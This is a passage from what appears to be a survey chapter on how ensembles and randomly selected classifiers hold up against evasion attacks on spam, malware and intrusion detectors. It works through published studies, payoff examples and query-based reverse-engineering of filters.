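Adversarial training helped more than combining models. Detectors trained on manipulated examples stopped over 95% of attacks of the same kind but remained vulnerable to other kinds. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on several attacks together and chose the mixture that maximised the share of inputs on which every attack failed. On Twitter spam, detectors trained this way stopped all of the attacks by a one-step gradient method, while those trained on an equal mixture stopped 76%. They also stopped 89% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, but detectors trained on the strongest attack for each input stopped 98%. The improvement came from training on a wider range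 of attacks, which a designer could also do with a single classifier.

### Treating a split vote as an alarm

Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement between members as a warning that the ensemble's answer may be wrong. Trees trained on different samples usually agree about inputs that resemble their training data, but their answers vary on inputs far from that data, where they have to extrapolate. A file that an attacker has only partly disguised may therefore split the vote.

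If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement between them is

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

A is 1 when the trees are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers labelled a file "uncertain" if A was below 0.5, meaning between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious". Someone then has to examine the file another way, such as by opening it in an isolated environment.

They tested the alarm on PDFrate with attacks that add decoy content to malicious files to make them look harmless. The attacker always knew the features and sometimes also knew the training data or the type of classifier. Each row covers 100 files:

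| What the attacker knows | Evade an ordinary majority vote | Still labelled benign with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 72 | 2 |
| Features and classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 |
| All three | 95 | 33 |

The alarm caught most of the files that the majority vote missed, and it marked few ordinary documents as uncertain. In a sample of 100,000 files from a real network, a version of PDFrate trained on a larger collection correctly labelled all 273 malicious files. It also labelled 455 legitimate files as uncertain and another 55 as malicious. An analyst would have had more false alarms than real ones, but a few hundred files is manageable.

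The uncertain files were also useful for training. In a separate set of 10,000 files, the original version labelled 200 as uncertain or malicious. Adding only those 200 to the training data improved its results on legitimate files almost as much as adding all 10,000.

A test on Android malware gave a less clear result. When Smutz and Stavrou withheld one family of malware at a time from the training data, their random forest labelled an average of 83% of the withheld family malicious or uncertain, while the original linear detector labelled 51% malicious. But the forest also flagged about 4.9% of legitimate apps, compared with about 1% for the linear detector, so part of its advantage comes from flagging more apps overall.

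Whether the ensemble raises an alarm depends on how the designer makes its members diverse. The researchers built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and tested them on 100 files designed to fool a single support vector machine. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble labelled 99 of the files malicious or uncertain. At 12.5%, only about five more features per member, it caught five. When the members had different training examples but all the features, it caught none. Members with the full feature set probably relied on the same features, so the attack fooled them together. Using fewer features also made the ensemble worse at recognising harmless files. At 5%, it correctly labelled only two of 100.

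An attacker who knows about the alarm can use the same kind of attack, but she has to change more votes so that most trees agree her file is benign. If a forest of 1,000 trees unanimously flags her file, she has to change 500 votes to get past an ordinary majority and 750 to avoid the uncertain range as well. An operator who blocks every uncertain file has in effect lowered the vote threshold from 50% to 25%, which also produces more false positives.

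Smutz and Stavrou's attacks only partly tested this. The decoy attack chose the disguise that scored lowest on a copy of the detector, but the finished file could not match that disguise exactly. The attack on the support vector machines targeted a single machine, not the ensemble. Pang and colleagues also suggested using low diversity between networks to detect attacks, but they too tested standard attacks that were not designed to avoid detection.

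Warren He and colleagues attacked ensembles by looking for changes to an input that would make the members agree on a wrong answer. One ensemble combined a general digit classifier with many specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and treated an image as suspicious if these classifiers disagreed. For every image tested, the researchers found a change that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists choose the same wrong digit. This took 81% more distortion than fooling one ordinary classifier, but the researchers still considered the changes small.

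An attack also defeated feature squeezing, which runs a classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. On handwritten digits, evading the whole system took only 23% more distortion than evading the colour reduction alone.

PDF files are harder to alter than images, because a careless change can stop the malicious code from working. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) automated the search by making random changes to malicious files and looking for variants that still worked but that the classifier labelled benign. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* reports success for all 500 malicious files against PDFrate and another detector. An attacker could search in the same way for variants that fewer than a quarter of the trees flag. PDFrate's website makes this easier by reporting the exact share of votes, so the attacker can see whether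 each change has led more trees to vote "benign". Smutz and Stavrou suggested that deployed detectors should hide that number.

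## Secret and randomly selected classifiers

Besides hiding PDFrate's vote count, a designer can conceal which member classifiers are in use and how much weight each has, or randomly choose which of them classify the next file.

### A fixed secret and a fresh draw

Suppose a company has two spam filters, and a spammer can disguise an e-mail advertising pills so that it gets past the first but not the second. If the company announces which filter it uses, she knows in advance whether the disguise will work. The company could instead toss a coin once to choose a filter and keep the choice secret. If the spammer then sends 1,000 copies, either all of them arrive or none do. If the company tosses the coin again for every message, about 500 arrive.

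A single disguised spam message has a 50% chance of getting through whether the company secretly picks one filter and keeps it or draws one at random for each message. The two approaches differ when the spammer sends many messages. A fixed choice protects the company only while it stays secret, and an employee might leak it or the spammer might infer it from which messages arrive. Random selection works even if the spammer knows both filters and the odds, because she still can't predict which filter will check the next message. But it never stops the disguise completely, and it treats legitimate senders inconsistently. A newsletter that only the second filter blocks will arrive some weeks and not others.

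Random training, as in bagging and random subspaces, differs from both because the finished ensemble always gives the same output for the same input. If the designer publishes it, an attacker can study it like any other fixed classifier.

### What an attacker does when she is unsure

In 2008, Biggio and colleagues illustrated the case for hiding the classifier with an example of two possible decision boundaries. The attacker gains 5 if her message gets through and nothing if it does not. She loses 3 by moving the message across the nearer boundary and 6 by moving it across both. The two boundaries are equally likely to be in use.

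If she knows that the nearer boundary is in use, she crosses it and gains 5 − 3 = 2. If she knows that the farther one is in use, she leaves the message unchanged, because evasion would bring a net loss. If she does not know which is in use, crossing only the nearer boundary works half the time, so she expects 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Crossing both always works but leaves her with −1. She therefore does best by leaving the message unchanged, and the filter catches it even when the nearer boundary is in use.

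The example depends on its costs. Suppose that crossing the nearer boundary costs 2 and crossing both costs 4:

| Costs | Change | Payoff if nearer boundary is in use | Payoff if farther boundary is in use | Expected payoff if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | Cross the nearer | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | Cross both | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | Cross the nearer | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | Cross both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

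The uncertain attacker now crosses both boundaries, so all her messages get through. Uncertainty still reduces her payoff: she earns 1, while an informed attacker would earn 3 or 1, for an average of 2.

The general proof in the 2008 paper has the same limitation. An uncertain attacker undervalues a change that would evade the filter in use, because she multiplies the gain by a probability below one, and overvalues a change that would fail, because she gives it some chance of success. So she can't do better on average than an attacker who knows the boundary, and she may do worse. She can't evade more often in this model either, because any change worth its cost to an attacker unsure of success is also worth it to one who is certain. Whether she evades less often depends on the costs. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*,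 described the benefit as forcing the attacker to make more changes for the same expected evasion rate, which also fits the second set of costs.

The proof compares an informed attacker with an uninformed one facing the same choice of filters, but it leaves out how the secret choice compares with the best filter the designer could publish. In the first version of the example, a designer who openly used the farther boundary would also deter the attacker every time.

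Secrecy can still reduce false alarms there. Suppose 2% of legitimate mail lies between the two boundaries. The farther boundary blocks all of it and the nearer one blocks none, so choosing between them by coin toss blocks 1% on average. If the designer instead uses the nearer boundary with probability q, crossing only that boundary earns the attacker 5q − 3, which is negative whenever q is below 0.6. The designer could therefore use the nearer boundary almost 60% of the time, block only about 0.8% of legitimate mail and still deter her. With costs of 2 and 4, no value of q deters her, because she always earns 1 by crossing both boundaries.

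### SpamAssassin with a hundred possible sets of weights

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on the TREC 2007 e-mails with all 619 SpamAssassin tests. They trained 100 linear support vector machines, each on 1,000 e-mails drawn at random from the same 10,000. This gave 100 different sets of weights, and the filter used one of them, chosen at random with equal probability.

The simulated spammer gained 5 for each delivered message and paid one unit for each point by which she lowered the tests' default scores, much as in Dalvi and colleagues' game. In one condition she knew which weights were in use. In the other she knew all 100 sets and their probabilities, but not which one the filter had chosen. The results are for 55,419 later e-mails:

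| Filter and attacker | Missed spam | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| Trained weights, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| Trained weights, attacker knows them | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| Trained weights, attacker is unsure | 11.21% | 0.69% |

Hiding the choice prevented about 45% of the additional misses that the attack caused. But the filter still missed more than eleven times as much spam as it did without an attack.

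Biggio and colleagues thought these results were pessimistic for the filter because a real spammer would not know the 100 candidates exactly and could not plan her changes on the test messages. She would also find it hard to set every test's score at will. But the spammer's limited budget helps the defence. An attacker with more to gain might make enough changes to satisfy nearly all 100 sets of weights at once, as the spammer does when crossing both boundaries costs only 4.

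The study also reports that uncertainty cut the attacker's average payoff from 0.98 to 0.56 per spam message. These figures are five times the share of missed spam, so they seem not to deduct anything for the changes she made. Her true payoffs must have been lower in both conditions.

The experiment shows that an attacker does worse when she does not know the weights, but it can't show that drawing one of the 100 sets in secret is safer than publishing their average. A published filter that used the average would have been a useful control. Because each set came from a random sample of e-mails, that filter would have been an ordinary bagged ensemble, which can be harder to evade even without secrecy.

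### Games in which both sides randomise

Rota Bulò and colleagues built randomness into training. They started from the static prediction games of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, in which a classifier chooses its weights while an attacker chooses how to alter the data, and neither sees the other's choice first. Let y be 1 for a malicious input and −1 for a legitimate one, and let a positive score mean "malicious". The two sides try to minimise these costs:

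classifier: (ρ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + total of max(0, 1 − y × score)

attacker: (ρ′/2) × (squared distance moved) + total of max(0, 1 + y × score)

The classifier's loss increases with the size of its weights and with inputs that it labels wrongly or only narrowly correctly. The attacker's loss increases with the changes made to the data and with inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The constants ρ and ρ′ set the balance between the two parts of each loss.

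In the randomised version, each side chooses a bell curve for every number it controls and draws the actual value from that curve. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Rota Bulò and colleagues proved that their game always has at least one equilibrium. They could have guaranteed a single equilibrium by changing the classifier's formula or strengthening the penalties, but they thought this might produce a worse classifier.

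The experiments tested linear classifiers on handwritten digits, on spam with 1,000 words as features, and on PDF files with 114 keywords, always at a false positive rate of 1%. In the spam and PDF tests, the randomised game and an earlier method based on Globerson and Roweis's work withstood attack better than an ordinary support vector machine, but the non-randomised game did not. On PDF files, the two robust methods detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

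The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, so uncertainty cannot explain this improvement. Rota Bulò and colleagues attributed the spam result to more even weights, and more generally to a boundary that fits more closely around the legitimate data. They left open what role the probability distributions play.

Their formulas suggest that it was small. Each player's cost function is convex in that player's own choices, so randomising a choice around its average never lowers the expected cost. For example, a weight fixed at 0.5 has a square of 0.25, while a weight equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 has an average square of 0.26. Each side therefore does best by randomising as little as the rules allow. The smallest standard deviation allowed was 0.001 for a weight and about 0.03 for a feature that runs from 0 to 1. The solution should be close to a fixed classifier trained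 against slightly noisy attacks, so the study provides little evidence about drawing classifiers at random in use.

### Models the attacker would not expect

In *Omni*, Shu, Xia and colleagues (2020) used a fixed ensemble that the attacker would probably not guess. They reasoned that an attacker would expect a defender to use the neural network with the best test accuracy. Omni searches through many settings, such as the number of units in each layer and the learning rate, and calls the most accurate network the expected model. It then picks "unexpected" models that are nearly as accurate but have very different settings.

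Omni measures the distance between two models by scoring the difference in each setting from 0 to 1 and averaging the scores. For a numerical setting, the score is the difference between the two models' values divided by the setting's range. For a choice among named options, the score is 0 if the models use the same option and 1 if they don't. Omni combines the selected models in a weighted sum and sets the weights with a search algorithm.

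The researchers tried six attacks on five collections of network traffic, Android malware and PDF files. The table gives accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Data | Expected model, no attack | Expected model | Adversarial training | Random ensemble | Unexpected models, equal weights | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio PDF | 99.6% | 55.4% | 66.5% | 45.9% | 63.6% | 74.4% |
| NSL-KDD | 84.8% | 44.9% | 67.3% | 47.2% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
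| CIC-IDS2017 | 92.6% | 46.2% | 61.3% | 42.9% | 59.6% | 70.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 94.5% | 54.1% | 63.4% | 51.1% | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| CICAndMal2017 | 95.5% | 43.5% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 68.5% |

Choosing accurate models with distant settings helped more reliably than combining randomly picked ones, and accuracy under attack tended to rise with the distance. With equal weights, these ensembles still did slightly worse than adversarial training on all five collections, so Omni's lead depends on its tuned weights. Shu and colleagues say they tuned the weights to maximise accuracy under attack. If they used the same attacks as in the final test, the last column overstates how well Omni would handle new ones.

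The accuracy figures also overstate how well the defence works. About 80% of the CIC-IDS2017 test records are benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would be about 80% accurate, whereas Omni's accuracy was between 70% and 77% under all six attacks. The attacks also appear to have altered benign records, which a real intruder has little reason to do, so these figures do not measure how much malicious traffic got through.

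How well secrecy protects an ensemble depends most on which model the attacker targets. Shu and colleagues assumed an attacker who aims at one model, and they did not claim that Omni would resist an adaptive attack. Their results are evidence that attacks transfer less well between networks with very different settings. An attacker who learned about Omni could repeat its search to build similar models, or attack the whole ensemble if she obtained it.

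### When a random draw beats every member

Selecting a classifier at random is useful only if the system remains harder to fool when the attacker knows every classifier in the pool. For example, one small change to a picture may fool neural network A and a different one may fool network B, while no permitted change fools both. The attacker always succeeds against either network alone, but she succeeds only half the time if a coin toss decides which network is used, because she has to choose one change.

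On some pictures, though, an attacker can fool network A but not network B. A defender who always uses B is safe on those pictures, while one who chooses between the networks by coin toss fails half the time. If a single change fools both networks, the coin toss doesn't help.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when the benefit outweighs the harm. Let eA and eB be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool A and B, and let R be the share on which she can fool either one but never both with the same change. A coin toss then fails on

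(eA + eB − R) / 2

of inputs. This is lower than both eA and eB only if R is larger than the difference between them. Suppose a single change fools both networks on 20% of inputs, and on another 20% the attacker can fool either one but not both. She can fool only A on 5% and only B on 10%. Then A fails on 45% of inputs, B on 50%, and the coin toss on (45 + 50 − 20) / 2 = 37.5%.

An uneven draw between two classifiers is never better than both an even draw and always using the same classifier. As the probability of choosing A rises from 0 to 1, the failure rate follows two straight lines that meet at one half, so it is lowest at 0, one half or 1. According to *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018), Vorobeychik and Li similarly found in 2014 that a defender should either choose uniformly at random or always use the most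 accurate classifier, depending on how much robustness matters compared with accuracy.

Adding members to the pool cannot eliminate evasion. If the system picks one of M members with equal probability and the attacker can fool at least one of them, she succeeds at least 1/M of the time. With ten members, her success rate is at least 10% on every input where any member is vulnerable. The rate stays at that minimum only if no change to the input fools two members at once, which is hard to achieve with networks trained on the same data.

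### The attack that missed

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization Matters* that, under mild conditions on the data, a randomised classifier can outperform any given deterministic one. They also trained one network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first, then chose between the two at random. In their tests, this pair withstood attack much better than a single adversarially trained network.

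They attacked the pair with a version of projected gradient descent that accounts for the random choice by averaging over the two networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that such attacks, though they look adaptive, can miss adversarial examples that are easy to find.

The reason is clearest for two linear classifiers, A and B. Suppose an input is a distance of 1 from each boundary, the attacker can move it by up to 1.5, and the directions towards the two boundaries are 120 degrees apart. Moving straight towards A's boundary fools A, so the attack has a 50% chance of success if the defender picks the classifier by coin toss. An attack that follows the average of the two slopes moves at 60 degrees to both directions. Over a distance of 1.5, it brings the input only 0.75 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. A researcher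 who used only the averaged attack would therefore report a failure rate of 0% on this input, when the true rate is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack targets the ensemble's members one at a time. It searches for a change that fools the next member and keeps it only if the changed input fools a larger share of the ensemble than before. In the linear example, it stops after fooling one classifier. They tested the attack on randomised ensembles with several network designs, data sets and limits on the size of a change, and found that the ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. This reversed the earlier results.

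This is consistent with the theory of when a draw helps. The networks in those ensembles evidently had too many weaknesses in common, or one was so much weaker than the other that including it made the draw worse. In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag used their conditions to design a new training method that adds networks one at a time to improve the draw as a whole. They reported that the resulting ensembles defended well against strong attacks that change every pixel slightly.

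Researchers also had a practical reason to keep working on random draws. A random draw requires running only one network on each input, while a vote among ten large networks requires running all ten.

### A published vote that does as well

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved that for every randomised two-class classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack, so the designer of a two-class detector can get the benefit of randomness without using it.

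The two networks from the earlier example show why. Suppose they are malware detectors, the percentages refer to malicious files, and the attacker knows everything about both. Each detector wrongly flags 2% of legitimate files, and 1% of legitimate files set off both. The designer can toss a coin between A and B or combine their labels with the OR or AND rule:

| System | Successful attacks | False alarms |
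|---|---|---|
| A alone | 45% | 2% |
| B alone | 50% | 2% |
| Coin toss | 37.5% | 2% |
| OR | 20% | 3% |
| AND | 55% | 1% |

To evade the OR rule, the attacker needs a single change that fools both detectors, which exists for 20% of the files. To evade the AND rule, she needs to fool only one detector, which is possible for 20 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 55%. The coin toss is exactly halfway between the two rules in both false alarms and successful attacks. OR is better than the coin toss if one percentage point of false alarms does less harm than 17.5 points of successful attacks, and AND is better if it does more. If the harms are equal, all three options are equally good.

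The same reasoning works for any number of equally likely members. If the attacker can fool at most 4 of 10 detectors with a single change, a random draw fails 40% of the time. A rule that needs at least k detectors to flag the file fails for k = 7, 8, 9 and 10, four of the ten possible rules. A random draw therefore performs like the average of all the voting rules from OR to AND, so at least one of those rules must be as good as the random draw.

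This result undermines much of the case for random draws in spam filtering and malware detection, but it does not rule them out. A designer who needs a false alarm rate between those of two voting rules can get it with a random draw, although adjusting the members' own thresholds would often work too. Running one member also takes less computation than running all of them. The proof covers only two classes, while most experiments with randomised neural networks use images in ten or more classes.

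The proof also assumes that the attacker can make any change within a fixed limit without penalty. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker incurs a penalty for her changes, which helps explain their more favourable conclusion. Biggio and colleagues' two boundaries show the difference this makes. When the penalties for crossing them are 3 and 6, choosing between them at random with equal probability deters the attacker completely and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. Publishing the farther boundary also deters her but blocks 2%, while publishing the nearer one blocks none but lets her through. The random choice is therefore better than the average of the two published filters. A designer who relies on this has to know roughly the attacker's penalty for evasion and her potential gain.

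### Drawing trees from clusters

Yang and Chen applied random selection to decision trees. They trained an ordinary random forest of 100 trees on Spambase, a collection of e-mails each described by 57 features, and found that nine features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. An attacker who changes those nine can affect most of the forest, whichever trees the defender uses.

Their method therefore changes the training before it adds any randomness in use. They measured how vulnerable each feature makes a tree by looking at the points where the tree splits on it:

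|share of attacks on one side − share of attacks on the other| × share of training examples that reach the split

Suppose 55% of the training e-mails reach a question about dollar signs, and spam makes up 90% of the e-mails on one side of it and 10% on the other. The score is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.55 = 0.44. Changing the number of dollar signs would move many spam messages to a branch where most e-mails are legitimate. The method regrows the forest with a penalty on high-scoring features that are easy to change, so the new trees spread their questions over more features.

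Yang and Chen's method groups trees that share vulnerable features into clusters. For each new input, it draws a few trees at random from every cluster, and those trees vote. On Spambase, it used ten clusters and drew five trees from each.

This gives a guarantee that holds whichever trees are drawn. If no feature appears in more than two clusters, changing one feature can affect at most ten of the 50 drawn trees. If all 50 trees flag a message, the attacker has to change at least three features to win a majority, even if she knows which trees will vote. But the guarantee comes from limiting how many clusters share a feature, as in the partitioned forests of Calzavara and colleagues. If a feature appears in all ten clusters, changing it might affect every tree drawn.

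The simulated attacker probed the detector with 50 malicious examples to learn which features to change and in what order, then changed them in that order. With up to four changes on Spambase, 64% of attacks evaded an ordinary random forest and 35% evaded the new system. With up to three changes on network traffic from Kyoto University, the figures were 95% and 55%. When not under attack, the new system performed about as well at detection as the ordinary forest.

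These improvements come from both better training and random selection. Yang and Chen also tested the reweighted forest without the random draw. It was less robust than the full system on Spambase, but on the Kyoto data the two systems took about the same number of changes to evade, perhaps because those records have only 14 features. Even the Spambase difference is not clearly due to the random draw. Drawing equally from all the clusters gives unusual trees more influence than they have in the whole forest, and a fixed choice of five trees per cluster would do the same. Without a comparison against such a fixed choice, it is hard to tell how much the randomness added.

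The attack was also fairly simple. Even the attacker with "complete knowledge" used random probing, just with more examples. She did not search for the smallest change that would fool most of the classifiers that could be drawn, though she could have tried this with methods like those of Kantchelian and colleagues.

### A 2026 ensemble and its attacker

New defences still use random selection. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) turned a single classifier into an ensemble of ten, each using a different set of features. They chose the features partly for their importance and partly for how little random noise in them affected the original classifier. They also added noise to the training data. For each input, the system randomly selects about a third of the ensemble's members and sums their probabilities.

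They tested it on 600 artificial examples with ten features, and removed one part of the design at a time:

| System | Accuracy without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| Without random selection | 96.5% | 35.63% |

Feature selection reduces successful attacks by about 19 percentage points and the random draw by only about three, so most of the protection remains without the draw. With at most 600 examples to attack, three points amount to fewer than 20 cases.

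Even that small benefit may depend on the attack. The simulated attacker uses a standard method that tests inputs along several lines and repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the boundary. The method assumes that the same input always gets the same answer. If a random draw accepts an input that the ensemble would flag nine times out of ten, the attacker places the boundary too close to the original message and spends the remaining queries in the wrong half of the interval.

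The attack as described does not average over the random choice. An adaptive attacker would estimate how often each input gets through, for example by sending it several times, and then search for one that usually does. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues cite Pinot and colleagues in support of randomisation but not Dbouk and Shanbhag's later attack. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the design on real data. Their system may well be harder to evade than the original support vector machine, but the evidence for this comes mainly from how they chose the features and trained the members.

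## Reverse-engineering an ensemble through queries

A spammer who sends test messages to her own account learns only whether the filter delivers or blocks each one. With enough of these results, she can still work out where the decision boundaries of the ensemble's classifiers lie, even if the filter picks classifiers at random.

### A cheap disguise instead of a full copy

In Lowd and Meek's version of the problem, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. She can submit any other message and see whether the filter blocks it. She also has an ideal message, such as the advertisement that would sell the most pills, and every change to it has a cost. She succeeds if she finds a message that the filter delivers and whose cost is within a fixed multiple of the lowest cost among all delivered messages. The number of queries may grow only polynomially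 with the number of features, for example as its square.

Suppose the filter is linear and the attacker can vary its features gradually, such as the share of capital letters. She changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the delivered message. When the label changes, the feature she changed last must have a nonzero weight. If that feature is the share of capitals, she tries the value halfway between those of the two messages, keeps the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold.

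The attacker then moves the message one unit of capitals from the boundary into the delivered side and measures every other feature against capitals. If she has to change a feature by two units before the filter blocks the message again, that feature has half the weight of capitals. With 500 features and about 20 queries for each, estimating all the weights takes roughly 10,000 queries. If the effort of changing features adds up across features, the easiest disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

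This gradual search doesn't work with yes-or-no features. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a good way to evade the filter. She starts with a message that the filter delivers, lists how it differs from her ideal one, and undoes each difference she can without getting the message blocked. Then she looks for two remaining changes that a single new one could replace, and continues until she finds no further improvement.

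The resulting disguise never needs more than twice as many changes as the best one. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would lower the score more than the attacker's two least effective changes together, so she could have replaced those two with that one.

### Two spam filters under test

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy model, which with two classes is the same as logistic regression. The attacker did not know the filters' 290,000 features, so she guessed that they included ordinary English words. Each row gives medians over up to 1,000 runs:

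| Words she could change | Filter | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

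The attacker's disguised messages usually needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and never more than 50% more. These figures leave out runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of messages.

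The naive Bayes filter had fewer large weights, and the attacker needed more than twice as many queries and changes to evade it. Evenly distributed weights, which ensemble training sometimes produces, can therefore slow down both attackers who already know the weights and those who have to discover them.

Some ensembles are no better protected than a single linear filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result for linear filters to classifiers whose blocked or delivered inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An attacker can find close to the smallest change that evades detection with polynomially many queries, without reconstructing the boundary. If the members are linear, the inputs an OR ensemble delivers form a convex region, since each must be on the legitimate side of every member's boundary. The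 inputs an AND ensemble blocks also form a convex region. A majority vote among linear members doesn't guarantee that either region is convex, so the result doesn't cover majority voting in general.

### What random answers change

Fresh random draws can mislead a search that halves intervals, and Lowd and Meek left open whether their approach would survive noisy answers.

The simplest way to overcome random answers is to repeat each query. Suppose a filter chooses between two linear classifiers with equal probability for each message. Messages that both classifiers block never arrive, messages that both accept always arrive, and the rest arrive half the time. If the spammer sends a message of the last kind ten times, she gets a mixture of answers 99.8% of the time. She then knows that the message lies between the two boundaries, and she can locate both with about ten times as many queries.

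A larger pool slows the attacker down. If the system picks a member at random for each query and only one in ten blocks a given message, she must send it 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it blocked at least once. But she may not care, since the message gets through nine times in ten.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* reports a test of repeated queries against a detector made of 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on half the features. The detector accepted an input with a probability equal to the share of members that voted "legitimate". Randomizing the decision this way reduced the attack's success by about 23% on average compared with a fixed vote, across five data sets that included phishing pages and recordings of mouse movements.

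The attacker then sent each probe five times and kept only those that the detector accepted every time. An input with an 80% chance of acceptance passes this check 33% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes only 3% of the time, so the probes she kept were mostly ones that nearly every member accepted. Her success rose again to within about 5% of its level against the fixed vote. This attacker had an easier task than a spammer, because any accepted input counted as a success, even if it no longer did anything malicious.

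### How well an attacker can learn a random draw

A classifier can in principle be very hard to reverse-engineer. If a filter delivers only two of all possible messages and the attacker knows one, she can find the other only by luck or by trying nearly every message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argued that practical filters lack this protection. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a kind of classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn the finished classifier by querying it and using its answers as labels for the defender's training method.

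Random selection makes her copy imperfect. Let pⱼ be the probability that the defender uses member j, and Δᵢⱼ the share of inputs on which members i and j disagree. If she copies member i perfectly, her copy's predictions are wrong for a share of inputs equal to

the sum, over every other member j, of pⱼ × Δᵢⱼ

According to the theorem, the attacker can efficiently bring her error as close as she likes to the smallest of these sums. With two members, this is Δ × min(p, 1 − p), and Vorobeychik and Li proved that she can do no better using the same kinds of classifier as the defender. If two filters disagree on 4% of mail and the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, she mispredicts 2% of the answers.

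With more members, the attacker may achieve a lower error than the formula gives. Suppose an ensemble has three members, each equally likely to answer a query, and each pair disagrees on 10% of inputs. Copying one member gives an error of 6.7%. Whenever the members disagree, two agree and the third differs, so two of the three pairs disagree. Such splits therefore occur on 15% of inputs. Predicting the majority label is wrong a third of the time on those inputs, which gives an overall error of 5%.

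The theorem assumes that the attacker has unlimited labelled examples from the same distribution as ordinary inputs and knows what kinds of classifier the defender might use. In a test on the Enron e-mails, the defender trained two filters on separate halves of the features and chose between them at random with equal probability. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the benefit shrank when the defender had more training data. Better-trained filters agree more often, since two filters that each err on 2% of mail can disagree on at most 4%.

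Vorobeychik and Li then asked when a defender with two classifiers should randomise. Let the errors be ε₁ and ε₂, with the second classifier at least as accurate, and let β be the importance of confusing the attacker, between 0 and 1. A coin toss is best if

β × Δ > (1 − β) × (ε₁ − ε₂)

and if the inequality goes the other way, the defender should always use the more accurate classifier. With errors of 4% and 2%, disagreement on 5% of inputs and β at one half, the coin toss wins.

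They also modelled a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts an input that certainly evades one classifier and evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. The best defence is again to choose between the classifiers by coin toss, which leaves the attacker with a success rate of 1 − Δ/2. For two filters that disagree on 4% of mail, that rate is 98%, so even the best defence stops only 2% of these attacks. In this model, more accurate classifiers are easier to attack because they disagree less often.

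That figure is based on how often the classifiers disagree on ordinary inputs, which is an unreliable predictor of transfer. The recommendation to toss a coin is more reliable, because it holds for any transfer rate that is the same in both directions. But Vorobeychik and Li leave out an attacker who looks for one input that evades both classifiers, and such an input would always succeed.

They found that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which alter a broad range of inputs without choosing each one carefully. They considered most spam closer to this kind of attack and personalised phishing closer to the targeted kind.

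A copy's error is also a poor measure of how safe the ensemble is. When a coin toss chooses between two linear filters, the answers are unpredictable only for messages between the two boundaries. A spammer who can change a message enough to cross both boundaries can evade the ensemble without predicting those answers.

### Random switching among hardware detectors

Hardware malware detectors classify running programs from events the processor counts, such as cache misses. An attacker who has reverse-engineered one of these detectors can write malware that evades it without running much slower. In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) proposed switching at random among several different detectors, and related the attacker's learning error to how often the detectors disagree.

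This idea may suit hardware detectors better than spam filters, because hardware detectors are less accurate and so can disagree more often. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes an early design with 90% accuracy. Two detectors that are each wrong 10% of the time could disagree on up to 20% of programs. If the defender chose between them at random each time, a perfect copy of either one would mispredict the defender's output up to 10% of the time. In exchange, the defender accepts the detectors' own 10% error rate.

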